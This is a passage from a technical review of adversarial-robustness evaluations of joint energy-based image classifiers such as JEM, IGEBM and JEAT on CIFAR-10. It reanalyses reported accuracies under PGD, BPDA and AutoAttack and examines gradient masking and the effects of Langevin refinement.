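Grathwohl and colleagues gave their PGD attack the gradients through the whole refinement chain, which the main IGEBM test had withheld. Because the chain is random, they averaged over n runs, both in the classifier and in the attack:

$$\log p_n(y\mid x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y\mid x_i)$$

where each xᵢ is the end of a separate chain that starts at x. They used n = 5. This is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), and they note that it makes the defence more deterministic and so easier to attack.

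Averaging logarithms also gives confident mistakes a lot of weight, so an attacker can succeed without fooling most of the runs. Suppose there are only two classes, three runs give the right class a probability of 0.9, and two runs give it 0.001. The average log-probability is −2.83 for the right class and −1.38 for the wrong one, so the classifier picks the wrong class even though most of its runs were right.

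To see whether five runs were enough, Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the attack on JEM-1 with ten and got very similar curves. The check matters more for JEM-10, whose randomness builds up over ten steps, but they didn't repeat the attack there because ten runs took too long. If each image took up to 16,000 gradient computations for JEM-0, five runs of ten steps each bring the total for JEM-10 to as many as 800,000 Langevin steps, and the attack has to differentiate through every one.

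In the resulting curves, robustness rises with each increase in refinement under both norms, though JEM-10 stays below adversarial training (AT) at many perturbation sizes. The curves have no numbers, but Croce and Hein worked out values from tables in one version of the paper. At 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, the values are 19.8% for JEM-0, 41.8% for JEM-1 and 47.6% for JEM-10. With 300 test images, the 95% interval for JEM-10 is about 42% to 53%, so it was level with Mądry's network, which scored 46%.

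A single step accounts for 22 of the 28 points that refinement seems to add. Such a large effect from one step is surprising, and would be easier to explain if the step were disrupting the attack rather than repairing the image.

Under the same attack, IGEBM with ten refinement steps had mixed results. For L-infinity perturbations, it was more robust than JEM above 12 and more robust than the AT baseline above 18, in units that again appear to be 1/255. For L2 perturbations, it overtook the AT baseline at 280 and JEM at 525, or about 1.1 and 2.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Du and Mordatch had reported that IGEBM overtook AT at an L-infinity size of 13, so the new test narrows the range in which IGEBM has an advantage. Access to the refinement gradients may not explain the difference, because the new attack also used twice as many iterations and 20 random restarts.

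IGEBM misclassifies half of all unmodified images, but it can still have the highest accuracy at these perturbation sizes because its accuracy falls slowly as the perturbation grows. This may mean that the model is robust to large changes, or that PGD is poor at finding the changes that would fool it.

### Testing for masked gradients

Grathwohl and colleagues knew that refinement might only be hiding the gradients, and two of their further tests bear on this.

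In the transfer test, Grathwohl et al. made adversarial images for JEM-0 and passed them to JEM-1 and JEM-10. Most of the images no longer fooled the models, and the researchers concluded that refinement can correct adversarial changes. They credit Alexander Meinke and Francesco Croce, a co-author of the AutoAttack paper, with suggesting the test.

However, these were the smallest successful changes, found by binary search, so the images lay just past the boundary. In the toy example, an attack that moves the image to 1.51 fools the plain classifier, and a single refinement step brings it back to 1.36. Almost any disturbance might bring back an image so close to the boundary. A harder test would use the whole permitted distance to push each image as far into the wrong class as possible.

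In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 on the full test set with methods that try to maximize the loss within 8/255, using five restarts. They then tested JEM-10 on the same adversarial images. JEM-0 classified 6.36% of the images correctly and JEM-10 classified 9.92%. Refinement raised accuracy by 28 points in the 2019 test but by less than 4 here, against an attack that did not account for it.

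Croce and Hein's results also support the explanation for the earlier transfer test. One of their attacks, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change and so returns images on or very near the decision boundary. JEM-10 had 63.07% accuracy on FAB's images, but only 11.69% under the best loss-maximising attack. Even JEM-0 had 66.48% accuracy on FAB's images, because the copy they ran wasn't perfectly deterministic and tiny variations were enough to make the attack fail. They concluded that FAB isn't suitable for testing randomised defences.

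For their other check, Grathwohl and colleagues compared PGD with the gradient-free boundary and pointwise attacks, and found PGD more effective. They reasoned that the gradient-free attacks should have been more effective if refinement had made the gradients vanish.

This rules out the worst case, in which PGD's gradients carry no information. But gradient-free attacks on images with 3,072 pixel values are often weak, so PGD could beat them and still be far weaker than the best possible attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack called Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The images it found for JEM-0 left JEM-10 with 79.32% accuracy. Another attack could lower that accuracy by 30 points and still overstate JEM-10's robustness by 40 points.

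A gradient attack that ignores refinement gives a more telling comparison. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) ran PGD on JEM's plain classifier and then refined the attacked images for ten steps. The model classified 12.55% of them correctly, compared with 9.29% without refinement. They note that this relatively weak attack did as well as or much better than the theoretically ideal one, which differentiates through the Langevin chain, and they suspect that the second derivatives obscure the gradient. Du and Mordatch had noticed the same pattern with IGEBM.

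| Attack on JEM-10 at 8/255 | Uses gradients through refinement? | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with five averaged runs, Grathwohl and colleagues | Yes | 47.6% |
| PGD on the plain classifier, Hill and colleagues | No | 12.55% |
| Best of several attacks on JEM-0, Croce and Hein | No | 9.92% |

Only part of the gap between the first row and the other two is due to refinement. The 2019 attack also overstated the robustness of JEM-0, giving 19.8% compared with Croce and Hein's 6.36%. That error is 13 points, compared with nearly 38 for JEM-10, so most of the additional error must come from how PGD handled the refinement steps. Using more than five runs would probably not have fixed it, since Croce and Hein found that the randomness had little influence on JEM.

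Neither re-test targeted the refinement steps, and no later attack on JEM-10 appears to have done so. This hardly matters for judging the original claim, because the simpler attacks already reduce JEM-10's accuracy to less than 10%, and a better attack could only lower it further.

### Longer chains

Grathwohl and colleagues expected that more refinement steps would make JEM even more robust, but they didn't have the computing power to attack longer chains. Hill and colleagues tried 1,500 steps on 1,000 images, again with the attack that ignores refinement. JEM's robust accuracy rose from 12.55% with ten steps to 23.8%, while its accuracy on unmodified images fell from 90.9% to 75.5%. The prediction therefore held, at least against this weak attack, but JEM lost more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness. Hill and colleagues attribute this poor trade-off to the oversaturated images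 that JEM's long chains produce. As in the toy example, refinement changes clean images as well as attacked ones, and here it changes some clean images so much that the classifier no longer recognises them.

Their own defence avoids this by using separate models for refinement and classification. A small energy-based model, trained without labels, refines the images, and an ordinary classifier, trained without attacks, labels them. They trained the energy-based model so that its long chains still end in realistic images, ran 1,500 steps from each input, and averaged the logits over 150 chains. To attack the defence, they used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which computes the loss gradient at the refined image and applies it to the original as if refinement had changed nothing. They averaged each gradient over 15 chains and used five restarts on the full CIFAR-10 test set.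 The defence kept 54.90% accuracy at 8/255 and 84.12% on unmodified images, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for Mądry's network and 62.5% and 89.7% for the strongest AT model in their comparison. Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, which suggests that JEM's ten steps may add little.

The 54.90% figure also calls for some caution. The same defence kept 78.91% when the attack ignored the sampling, so adapting the attack removed 24 points, and the adapted attack still relies on BPDA, which is only an approximation. Hill and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to chaos, in which small changes to the input grow along the chain until the attacker can't obtain informative gradients. The attack can fail for this reason even if adversarial images exist.

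Later work on diffusion models, which clean an image by adding noise and then removing it, shows how much a better attack can lower measured robustness. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the DiffPure defence and reported that it beat the best Langevin-based defences, including Hill's, by at least 11.31 points under BPDA with averaging. It also notes that most earlier defences with a sampling loop can't be tested directly with AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) then attacked DiffPure using gradients through the whole process, averaged over many runs, and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from the 71.29% first reported to 45.83%. Full gradients strengthened the attack on DiffPure but seem to have weakened attacks on JEM and IGEBM, so an evaluation of a refinement defence has to try attacks with and without full gradients and report the lower accuracy.

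## 2020–2021: independent tests of JEM at a fixed perturbation size

Refinement turned out to add little to JEM's robustness, so the remaining question is how robust the plain classifier, JEM-0, is. The 2019 paper showed JEM-0's robustness only as a curve, but several groups have since measured it at a perturbation size of 8/255.

As a baseline for JEAT, their method of adding attacked images to joint training, Zhu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that JEM's developers had released. It correctly classified 92.90% of unmodified images and 6.11% of images attacked with PGD-20 at 8/255. A program that always answered "truck" would score 10% with or without an attack, because a tenth of the test images are trucks.

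Standard classifiers are even less robust than JEM-0 at 8/255, by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. In the same paper, the accuracy of a standard network with JEM's architecture fell from 94.39% to 0.12% under an attack of this size. Hill and colleagues saw another standard classifier's accuracy fall from 95.30% to zero.

Joint training may not account for all of those points. JEM's training also added random noise to every image and left out batch normalisation, and neither paper reports results for a standard classifier trained in the same way. The noise could matter, since Zhu and colleagues describe training on noisy images as "blind adversarial training", because random changes sometimes point in a harmful direction and the network learns to tolerate them.

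### Where the 9.29% comes from

Zhu and colleagues report in a footnote that Lee, Yang and Oh (2020) found 9.29% for JEM in the same setting, with their own implementation. Hill and colleagues also report 9.29% for JEM's plain classifier, and both Hill's and Zhu's papers give 32.19% for IGEBM, the older and less accurate energy-based model. Separate attacks on 10,000 images would rarely produce identical figures, let alone for two different networks. Most likely one experiment produced the figures and later papers copied them, so it is safer to count 9.29% as a single measurement.

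The other results still largely agree without it. Croce and Hein, who were studying attacks and had no rival defence to promote, got 6.36%. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) later reported 8.20% for JEM under AutoAttack.

| Test of JEM-0 at 8/255 | Attack | Restarts | Images | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, read from the curve | PGD, 40 steps, binary search | 20 | 300 | 19.8% |
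| Hill and colleagues | PGD | – | full test set | 9.29% |
| Croce and Hein | best of several attacks | 5 | full test set | 6.36% |
| Zhu and colleagues | PGD-20 | not reported | not reported | 6.11% |
| *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* | AutoAttack | – | 512 | 8.20% |

AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD-20, yet its figure of 8.20% is higher than Zhu's 6.11%. With only 512 images, the 95% interval around 8.20% runs from about 5.8% to 10.6%, so the difference could be chance. The gap between Hill's 9.29% and the 6.36% figure is too large to be chance on the full test set, and probably means that Hill's attack was somewhat weaker. Measured robustness is only an upper limit on true robustness, so the lower figures are the better estimates.

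It is less clear which attack Zhu and colleagues ran. They name PGD-20 in both their table and their text, but they also say they followed a "standard evaluation method", citing one benchmark and linking to the website of another, RobustBench, whose standard test is AutoAttack. Whichever attack they used, it broke JEM-0, so the uncertainty is only about how much effort that took.

The later tests appear to have used the same released network, so they don't measure how much robustness varies between training runs. Yang and Ji found similar curves for JEM++, which is a little evidence about that variation, but they didn't give a number for 8/255 alongside the curves.

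### How a curve can look good and end near zero

The 2019 curves put JEM-0 clearly above the standard classifier, and 6% at 8/255 is compatible with that. Suppose joint training made the smallest successful change c times as large for every image. The joint model's curve would then be the standard curve stretched sideways:

$$\rho_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon)=\rho_{\text{standard}}(\varepsilon/c)$$

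The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier kept 55.6% accuracy at 1/255, 22.9% at 2/255 and 8.6% at 3/255 under PGD. With c = 8/3, the joint model would have 55.6% at about 2.7/255, 22.9% at about 5.3/255 and 8.6% at 8/255. At 2.7/255 it would lead the ordinary classifier by more than 30 points. This would be a large improvement, since an attacker would need changes nearly three times as big for the same effect. But at 8/255, the size that most papers report, the joint model would still get more than nine images in ten wrong.

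There is some evidence that JEM's robustness is concentrated at small perturbations. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, JEM kept 26.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, alters each by about 2.3/255. An L2 limit isn't equivalent to a limit on each pixel value, but the L2 attack roughly tests JEM at a smaller perturbation size, where it does better.

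### Why the 2019 attack found fewer errors

The 2019 curve passes through 19.8% at 8/255, about 14 points above Zhu's figure, so the shape of the curve doesn't fully explain the gap. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a sample of 300 images gives an interval of roughly 15% to 24%. A different network is also unlikely, because the released one has a clean accuracy of 92.8% to 92.9% and the 2019 paper reports 92.9%.

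That leaves the attack, which is surprising at first because Grathwohl and colleagues used twice as many steps as PGD-20 and restarted 20 times from random points. But the attack's strength also depends on the step size, which the paper doesn't give. Forty steps can move a pixel value across its full permitted range of 2ε only if each step is at least ε/20, and restarts don't help much if the steps are too small in every run.

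Binary search can also make a model look more robust than it is, because after PGD fails at some size, the search only tries larger ones. Suppose an image has an adversarial version at 6/255, but PGD misses it when run at 10/255. The search will then report a smallest successful change above 10/255. It can't make a model look less robust than it is, because every success is a real adversarial example. Twenty restarts make misses rarer, but any that remain raise the curve.

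Nobody seems to have rerun the 2019 attack with other settings, so exactly what was wrong with it is still a guess. At 8/255, the 2019 attack and the re-tests both rank adversarial training (AT) first, JEM-0 second and the standard classifier last. Their results differ on whether JEM-0 is closer to AT or to the standard classifier. Mądry's AT network scores about 46%, so an accuracy of 19.8% puts JEM-0 about two-fifths of the way from the standard classifier to AT, and 6.11% puts it about an eighth of the way.

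### Was refinement switched off?

Zhu and colleagues probably tested JEM without refinement. They don't mention refinement, but they report a clean accuracy of 92.90%, whereas even one refinement step lowered JEM's clean accuracy to 92.31% in Croce and Hein's tests. Hill and colleagues state that their 9.29% is for the base classifier.

So neither figure is for JEM-10, the version for which the 2019 paper made its strongest claim. Zhu and colleagues overlook this distinction when they cite 6.11% as evidence against the claim that JEM's robustness is comparable to that of adversarial training. The 6.11% figure alone doesn't show whether ten Langevin steps restore much of the lost accuracy. The attacks on JEM-10 described earlier, which reduced its accuracy to 9.92% and 12.55%, show that they do not.

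### IGEBM at the same size

IGEBM was much more robust than JEM in these tests. Zhu and colleagues list 45.06% accuracy on unmodified images and 32.19% under PGD-20 at 8/255. IGEBM's accuracy under attack was thus about 71% of its clean accuracy, compared with less than 7% for JEM-0. Hill and colleagues measured a slightly higher clean accuracy, 47.14%. With ten refinement steps, IGEBM's robust accuracy rose to 36.74%, but the attack did not account for those steps. Extending the chain to 1,500 steps gave 37.5% on 1,000 images.

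In 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues found IGEBM more robust than JEM only at L-infinity perturbation sizes above 12. Under Hill's attack, with ten refinement steps for both models, IGEBM is already 24 points ahead at size 8. The 2019 crossing probably appeared at 12 because the earlier attack had greatly overestimated the robustness of refined JEM.

Grathwohl and colleagues point out that IGEBM was trained with extra regularisers for stability, whose effect on the finished model is unclear. Its robustness may come from those, so we can't conclude that energy-based training produces robustness and that JEM gave it up for accuracy. The 32.19% figure also comes from a plain PGD attack on a model whose gradients had already looked suspicious, and a stronger attack could lower it. Even at face value, IGEBM is about 14 points less accurate than Mądry's network under attack and about 40 points less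 accurate on unmodified images.

### Adversarial training outside its own norm

One objection in JEM's defense was that each adversarially trained (AT) network had been tested only under the norm it was trained for. The 2019 paper did not test AT networks under the other norm, but *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* does. All figures below are for AutoAttack on 512 images. The AT networks are two pairs that were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

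| Model | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEM | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| AT against L-infinity attacks | 63.28% and 70.90% | 64.65% and 69.73% |
| AT against L2 attacks | 49.41% and 53.32% | 81.05% and 84.77% |

AT is much less robust when trained for the wrong norm, but it still beats JEM by 38 to 45 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these AT networks are much larger than JEM and were trained on the extra images. Those advantages may explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it, and anyone claiming that they do would need evidence.

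The same table includes an attack that slightly warps the image instead of changing pixel values independently. None of these networks was trained against it, so a model with general-purpose robustness should have an advantage. The four AT networks kept between 2.93% and 5.27% accuracy, and JEM kept 0.05%.

Part of the 2019 argument for expecting JEM to match AT was that AT resembles score matching, which fits the slope of the model's log-density to that of the data. Zhu and colleagues also computed the score-matching objective for the joint energy (lower is better) and got 6.97 for a standard classifier, 2.83 for an AT network and 0.330 for JEM. JEM therefore fits the slopes much better than the AT network does, yet it is far easier to attack. A low score-matching objective isn't enough to make a classifier as robust as an AT network.

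### How the 2019 wording holds up

Grathwohl and colleagues described JEM's robustness more cautiously than some later summaries of their paper. They wrote that JEM "for many epsilons falls below" the best adversarial training, and that energy-based training alone gives a noticeable improvement over a standard classifier. The re-tests support both statements, although the first greatly understates the shortfall at 8/255. Grathwohl and colleagues also released the network, which allowed others to find this shortfall.

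The JEM paper also made stronger claims. It said that more refinement raises robustness "to levels at robustness-specific approaches", and its introduction lists robustness among the benefits of a model that performs "on par with or better than hand-tailored methods for multiple tasks". At 8/255, the claim to match robustness-specific approaches is wrong for every version of JEM that anyone has re-tested. The attack available to the researchers, 40-step PGD, did show JEM-10 level with Mądry's network, so the claim followed from their data. Their mistake was to treat that attack, backed up by weak gradient-free attacks, as strong enough to support the claim.

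## 2020–2022: adding adversarial examples to joint training

Joint training alone leaves JEM with about 6% accuracy at 8/255, so an obvious remedy is to also train on attacked images, as adversarial training (AT) does. Three groups tried this combination between 2020 and 2022. Two of them published robust accuracies, 52% and 31%, compared with about 46% for Mądry's AT network.

### The flat-energy argument

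Zhu and colleagues argue that both kinds of training flatten the energy around real images. Joint training draws low-energy samples from the model and raises their energy, while adversarial training finds points close to a real image where the joint energy E(x,y) is high and lowers it there. If the energy is nearly flat within the distance an attack is allowed to move an image, the attack can raise it only slightly.

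To check the second half of this, they tracked the energies during 50 epochs (passes through the training set) of ordinary AT on CIFAR-10. The attacks raised the joint energy and the weight updates lowered it again. The updates sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the marginal energy, as expected, since the loss ignores any shift common to all the logits. "High energy" therefore means high joint energy here. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues found in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* that attacks which aim for any wrong class lower the marginal energy relative to the original image.

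The evidence that the energy becomes flat is weaker. Zhu and colleagues plotted E(x,y) around a photograph along two random directions. With a standard classifier, the surface was steep and its lowest point was away from the photograph. AT made the surface smoother and lower. But attackers don't choose directions at random, so an energy could look flat in such a plot and still be steep in the directions an attack would find. In the earlier gradient example, the worst change affected the loss more than fifty times as much as a typical random one.

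Even a flat joint energy wouldn't be enough to make the classifier robust. In the three-class network with logits (4, 1, 0), where class 1 is correct, an attack that raises the second logit from 1 to 5 changes the prediction to class 2, but E(x,y) for the correct class stays at −4.

It is also unclear why raising the energy of JEM's samples should flatten the energy around real images, since nothing keeps the samples close to those images. Better sampling might even reduce robustness. In *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022), a later version of JEM became less robust when trained with more Langevin steps per update. The paper explains this with Zhu's account, in which longer chains end closer to real images, so raising the energy at their end points steepens the slope around those images.

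### A penalty for changed predictions

Lee, Yang and Oh (2020), whose measurement of JEM appeared earlier, kept the network as it was and changed the loss. According to *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of work on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, they combined an energy term, trained with short Langevin chains, with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities for an image x and for its attacked version x′. In its usual direction, this is

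$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{k}p(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(k\mid x)}{p(k\mid x')}$$

The penalty is zero when the two predictions agree. With two classes and a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1), an attack that shifts the prediction to (0.5, 0.5) gives a penalty of 0.37, and one that reverses it to (0.1, 0.9) gives 1.76. Because the penalty compares whole predictions, it responds to a rise in a wrong class's logit as well as a fall in the correct class's logit.

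The survey lists 52.36% robust accuracy for this model on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, about 43 points above the 9.29% that Lee and colleagues had measured for JEM. It describes the model's clean accuracy as slightly below that of the best methods.

The survey also calls the model's robustness superior to the state of the art, but its own table doesn't support this. Under PGD of the same size, the table gives 57.40% for AT that starts from a pretrained network and 50.40% for AT that also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. Both methods date from 2019, and neither trains an energy function. Lee's model was about as robust as good AT of its time, though the attacks were run separately for each method and differences of a few points mean little.

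It is also unclear whether the energy term contributed to the 52.36%. TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019, already used a KL penalty of this kind. Testing the energy term's contribution would require training the same network with the penalty but without the energy term, and the survey mentions no such comparison. The energy term was also meant to help the model recognise unfamiliar images. The survey reports an AUROC of 87% for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers, meaning that a random CIFAR-10 image has an 87% chance of scoring higher than a random SVHN image. JEM's class confidence alone reaches 89%.

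### How JEAT trains

Zhu and colleagues built their method, Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), around the joint energy. An ordinary attack climbs the cross-entropy, E(x,y) − E(x). JEAT's attack climbs E(x,y) alone, which simply means pushing down the correct logit. Writing out the gradient of the ordinary loss shows what this leaves out:

$$\nabla_x\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]=\bigl(1-p(y\mid x)\bigr)\Bigl[\sum_{k\neq y}w_k\,\nabla_x f(x)[k]-\nabla_x f(x)[y]\Bigr],\qquad w_k=\frac{p(k\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}$$

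The ordinary attack lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, giving most weight to the most likely wrong class. The energy attack keeps only the last term, so it doesn't account for which wrong class is close. Its advantage is that it drops the factor 1 − p(y|x), which a computer can round to zero when a network is very confident.

Against a standard network with JEM's architecture, the two attacks did equally well at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack left 0.12% accuracy and the energy attack left 0.11%. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary attack cut accuracy from 78.54% to 0.08%, and the energy attack cut it to 0.10%. An attack on joint energy alone is evidently enough to break a standard classifier. It is hard to tell from these results which attack is stronger, because both left almost no correct predictions. A test at 1/255, or against an AT network, would distinguish them better.

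One JEAT update has three steps.

1. Change every pixel value of a labelled image by a random amount within the limit ε. Then take a single step of size ε in the direction that raises E(x,y), and cut back any change that exceeds ε. Since the step is as large as the limit, every pixel value ends up on the attack's side of its original value, on average by three quarters of ε. Call the result x′.
2. Run K Langevin steps down the marginal energy, starting from noise or from a replay buffer as in JEM. Call the result x̂ and store it in the buffer.
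3. Add the cross-entropy on x′ to the likelihood loss, with x′ in place of the real image, and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

As in JEM, the marginal energy of the training image cancels:

$$L=\underbrace{E(x',y)-E(x')}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\underbrace{E(x')-E(\hat x)}_{\text{likelihood}}=E(x',y)-E(\hat x)$$

(The main text of Zhu's paper prints the likelihood gradient with a wrong sign. The pseudocode and the appendix agree with the version here.)

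JEAT's attack seems a natural choice because it raises E(x′,y), the only part of the loss that an attack can raise, given that the attacker has no influence on x̂. A preliminary version, PreJEAT, used the same attack but trained on ordinary cross-entropy, so the attack raised the energy while the update reduced a different quantity. Zhu and colleagues introduced the likelihood term partly to remove this mismatch.

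As in JEM, though, the cancellation means that only the Langevin samples keep the wrong logits low, and these samples may be far from any photograph. PGD at test time maximises the full cross-entropy, so unlike JEAT's own attack, it can search for changes that raise a wrong logit. Lee's KL penalty covers such changes, which may be one reason Lee's figure is 22 points higher. PreJEAT's cross-entropy also lowers the wrong logits, so PreJEAT's robust accuracy would help test this explanation, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

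### JEAT's results

JEAT kept 30.55% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with JEM's 6.11% in the same test.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEM | 92.90% | 6.11% |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 30.55% |
| IGEBM | 45.06% | 32.19% |
| Mądry's AT network, as listed by Hill and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Lee's model, as listed in the survey | – | 52.36% |

JEAT and JEM share an architecture, and Zhu and colleagues list the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for both. Most of the 24-point gain must therefore come from training on attacked images. This training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points but hardly affected image quality. JEAT's FID was 38.24 and JEM's was 38.40, while an AT network used as an image generator scored 60.90.

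The paper's results don't support the abstract's claim of "new state-of-the-art robustness under a wide range of attacks". The paper reports JEAT's robust accuracy only under PGD-20, and in the same table IGEBM, from 2019, scores higher. The experiments section claims only that JEAT's robustness is comparable with that of other hybrid models.

The paper's table includes no network trained with adversarial training (AT), although Zhu and colleagues trained models with three AT methods, including TRADES and Fast adversarial training. Fast adversarial training would have been the fairest comparison because, like JEAT, it uses a single attack step from a random start. Mądry's network, trained with a multi-step attack, is 15 points more accurate than JEAT under attack and 2 points more accurate on unmodified images. Adding attacks to training made the joint model much more robust, but anyone who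 only wanted a robust classifier would have done better with AT alone.

JEAT also gives a reason to doubt that flat energy makes a classifier robust. Its score-matching objective for the joint energy was 0.023, the lowest of the four models that Zhu and colleagues compared and far below the AT network's 2.83. They read a low value as a sign of a good generative model, but a constant energy, which has no slope or curvature, would score exactly zero, and a perfect fit to the data would score below zero. JEAT's value is therefore what one would expect from a nearly flat energy, which agrees with its contour plots. AT networks have steeper energies by this measure, yet the good ones withstand PGD better than JEAT does.

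Flatness may be more useful for refinement. When Zhu and colleagues ran Langevin steps from a real photograph, the image barely changed under JEAT but became visibly worse under a standard classifier's energy. This suggests that refinement would reduce clean accuracy less for JEAT than for JEM. JEAT's chains also removed heavy random noise from images, but Zhu and colleagues did not test them on adversarial perturbations, so it is unclear whether refinement would also undo an attack.

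### Attacked images in JEM++

In the short workshop paper *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) added AT to JEM++, a faster and more stable version of JEM. Their training attack was stronger than JEAT's single-step attack, taking 15 PGD steps and changing each pixel value by up to 0.1. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, the range they mention for generated images, this limit is about 13/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

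They report that AT made the model more stable to train and more robust. However, all the paper's measurements are of generated images. It gives neither robust nor clean accuracy, so its results can't be compared with JEAT's 30.55%.

To generate an image, Korst and Asadulaev sample a starting point from a rough statistical model of the training images. They attack it with PGD until the network assigns it to the desired class, then smooth the result with Langevin steps down the joint energy. They score the images by FID and Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes.

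| Model | Inception Score | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEM++ | 7.54 | 48.25 |
| AT classifier alone | 7.05 | 85.12 |
| JEM++ with AT, Langevin steps only | 8.71 | 41.17 |
| JEM++ with AT, PGD then Langevin steps | 9.28 | 47.92 |

Adversarial training improved both the Inception Score and FID when the model generated images with Langevin steps alone. Starting with PGD raised the Inception Score further but lost nearly all of the FID gain. Korst and Asadulaev note that their model tends to produce less varied images, which could explain the loss, since FID also penalises a lack of variety.

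Their case for robustness relies on the observation that PGD on a robust network adds recognisable features of the target class, which links robustness to image generation. Inferring robustness from image generation is unreliable, however, because JEM generates far better images than an AT classifier but misclassifies 94% of attacked images. Zhu and colleagues also got recognisable cars, birds and ships from classifiers trained on images with random noise and no attacks. Stronger noise made the generated images clearer, with almost the same clean accuracy. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (Wang, 2022) offers another energy-based explanation of why AT networks can generate images, and the gains it reports are also in sample quality.

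### Binary adversarial training as likelihood training

Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022), went further and replaced Langevin sampling with an attack. Their network has a single output f(x), and the energy is E(x) = −f(x). The attack starts from an image in 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection, and takes PGD steps that raise f, with no limit on the total distance from the starting image. Training teaches the network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs as real and the final attacked images as not real.

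With σ for the logistic function, which turns f(x) into the probability of "real", each update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[(1-\sigma(f(x)))\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}\bigl[\sigma(f(x))\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\bigr]$$

Without the weights 1 − σ and σ, this would be the likelihood gradient with PGD samples in place of Langevin samples. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the method as approximate likelihood training.

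The weights concentrate each update on the network's mistakes. A photograph with f = 3 already has a 95% probability of being real, so it gets a weight of only 0.05, while an attacked image with f = 3 gets 0.95. Once the network separates the two groups well, the updates become small. When Yin and colleagues removed the weights but kept the PGD samples, the gap between the two groups' outputs grew until the numbers overflowed, even at a learning rate of one in a million. JEM's training loss has no weights like these on its energy terms, which may partly explain why it diverged so often.

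Because of the weights, the network doesn't learn how likely different real images are. If the attacked images matched the data perfectly, the update would vanish only where σ(f) = ½, so every real image would have the same energy. The network still learns where real images lie, but this depends on starting the attacks from varied points. In a two-dimensional test where all attacks began in one corner, regions of falsely low energy remained elsewhere because no attack had reached them. On CIFAR-10 the method reached an FID of 13.21, far better than JEM or JEAT.

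Yin and colleagues also demonstrate a different kind of robustness from JEM's. Their network has no class labels, so it can't have a robust accuracy. They instead used AutoAttack, with an L2 limit of 1.0, to test whether an attacker can disguise an unfamiliar image as a familiar one. For SVHN house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs, their model's AUROC fell from 93.0% to 81.6%. JEM's fell from 89.3% to 7.3%, so after the attack JEM assigned higher confidence to the house number than to the photograph in about 93% of pairs. RATIO, a classifier trained on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, still had an AUROC of 81.3% after the attack.

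JEM was trained on Langevin samples that started from noise, while the other two models were trained on attacks on real images from outside the training set. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to those images. The comparison can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the attacks, because JEM's training used neither.

Binary adversarial training (AT) is closer to joint training than to Mądry's method, ordinary AT. The binary attack lowers the energy of an unfamiliar image and the update raises it again, as joint training does with Langevin samples. In ordinary AT, the attack raises the joint energy of a labelled photograph and the update lowers it. Binary AT's link to likelihood training therefore doesn't explain why ordinary AT protects a classifier's labels, and a joint model built on binary AT still needs separate training against attacks on its labels. *Joint Discriminative-Generative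 Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) later combined the two kinds of training.

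## 2021–2023: more stable training in JEM++, VERA and SADA-JEM

Other researchers trained without attacked images and worked on a more basic problem with JEM, whose training often collapsed partway through. Their changes made joint models quicker to train and, by 2022, almost as accurate as standard classifiers. The published tests suggest that these improvements didn't increase robustness, although one might expect them to if joint training is what made JEM somewhat more robust than a standard classifier.

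### Why training collapsed

Grathwohl and colleagues describe a stable region in which real photographs and generated images have similar energies, so the network has to learn something about images to tell the two apart. Training becomes unstable when the replay buffer supplies an image with higher energy than random noise. The gradient for this image can be orders of magnitude larger than those for the rest of the batch, and the model diverges.

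The loss makes recovery difficult because its sample term, −E(x̂), falls without limit as the sample's energy rises. Normally the next Langevin chain brings the energy back down, but if 20 steps aren't enough, the next update raises it further. The weights in Yin and colleagues' binary method guard against this. An image with an energy of 38 would get a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so it would have practically no effect on the update.

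Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping gradients, clipping energies and ignoring images with atypical energies, but found none of these stabilised training without harming the model. A lower learning rate and longer chains helped, but both slow training. Mostly they restarted from a saved copy of the network with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, and they increased the chain length from 20 steps to 40.

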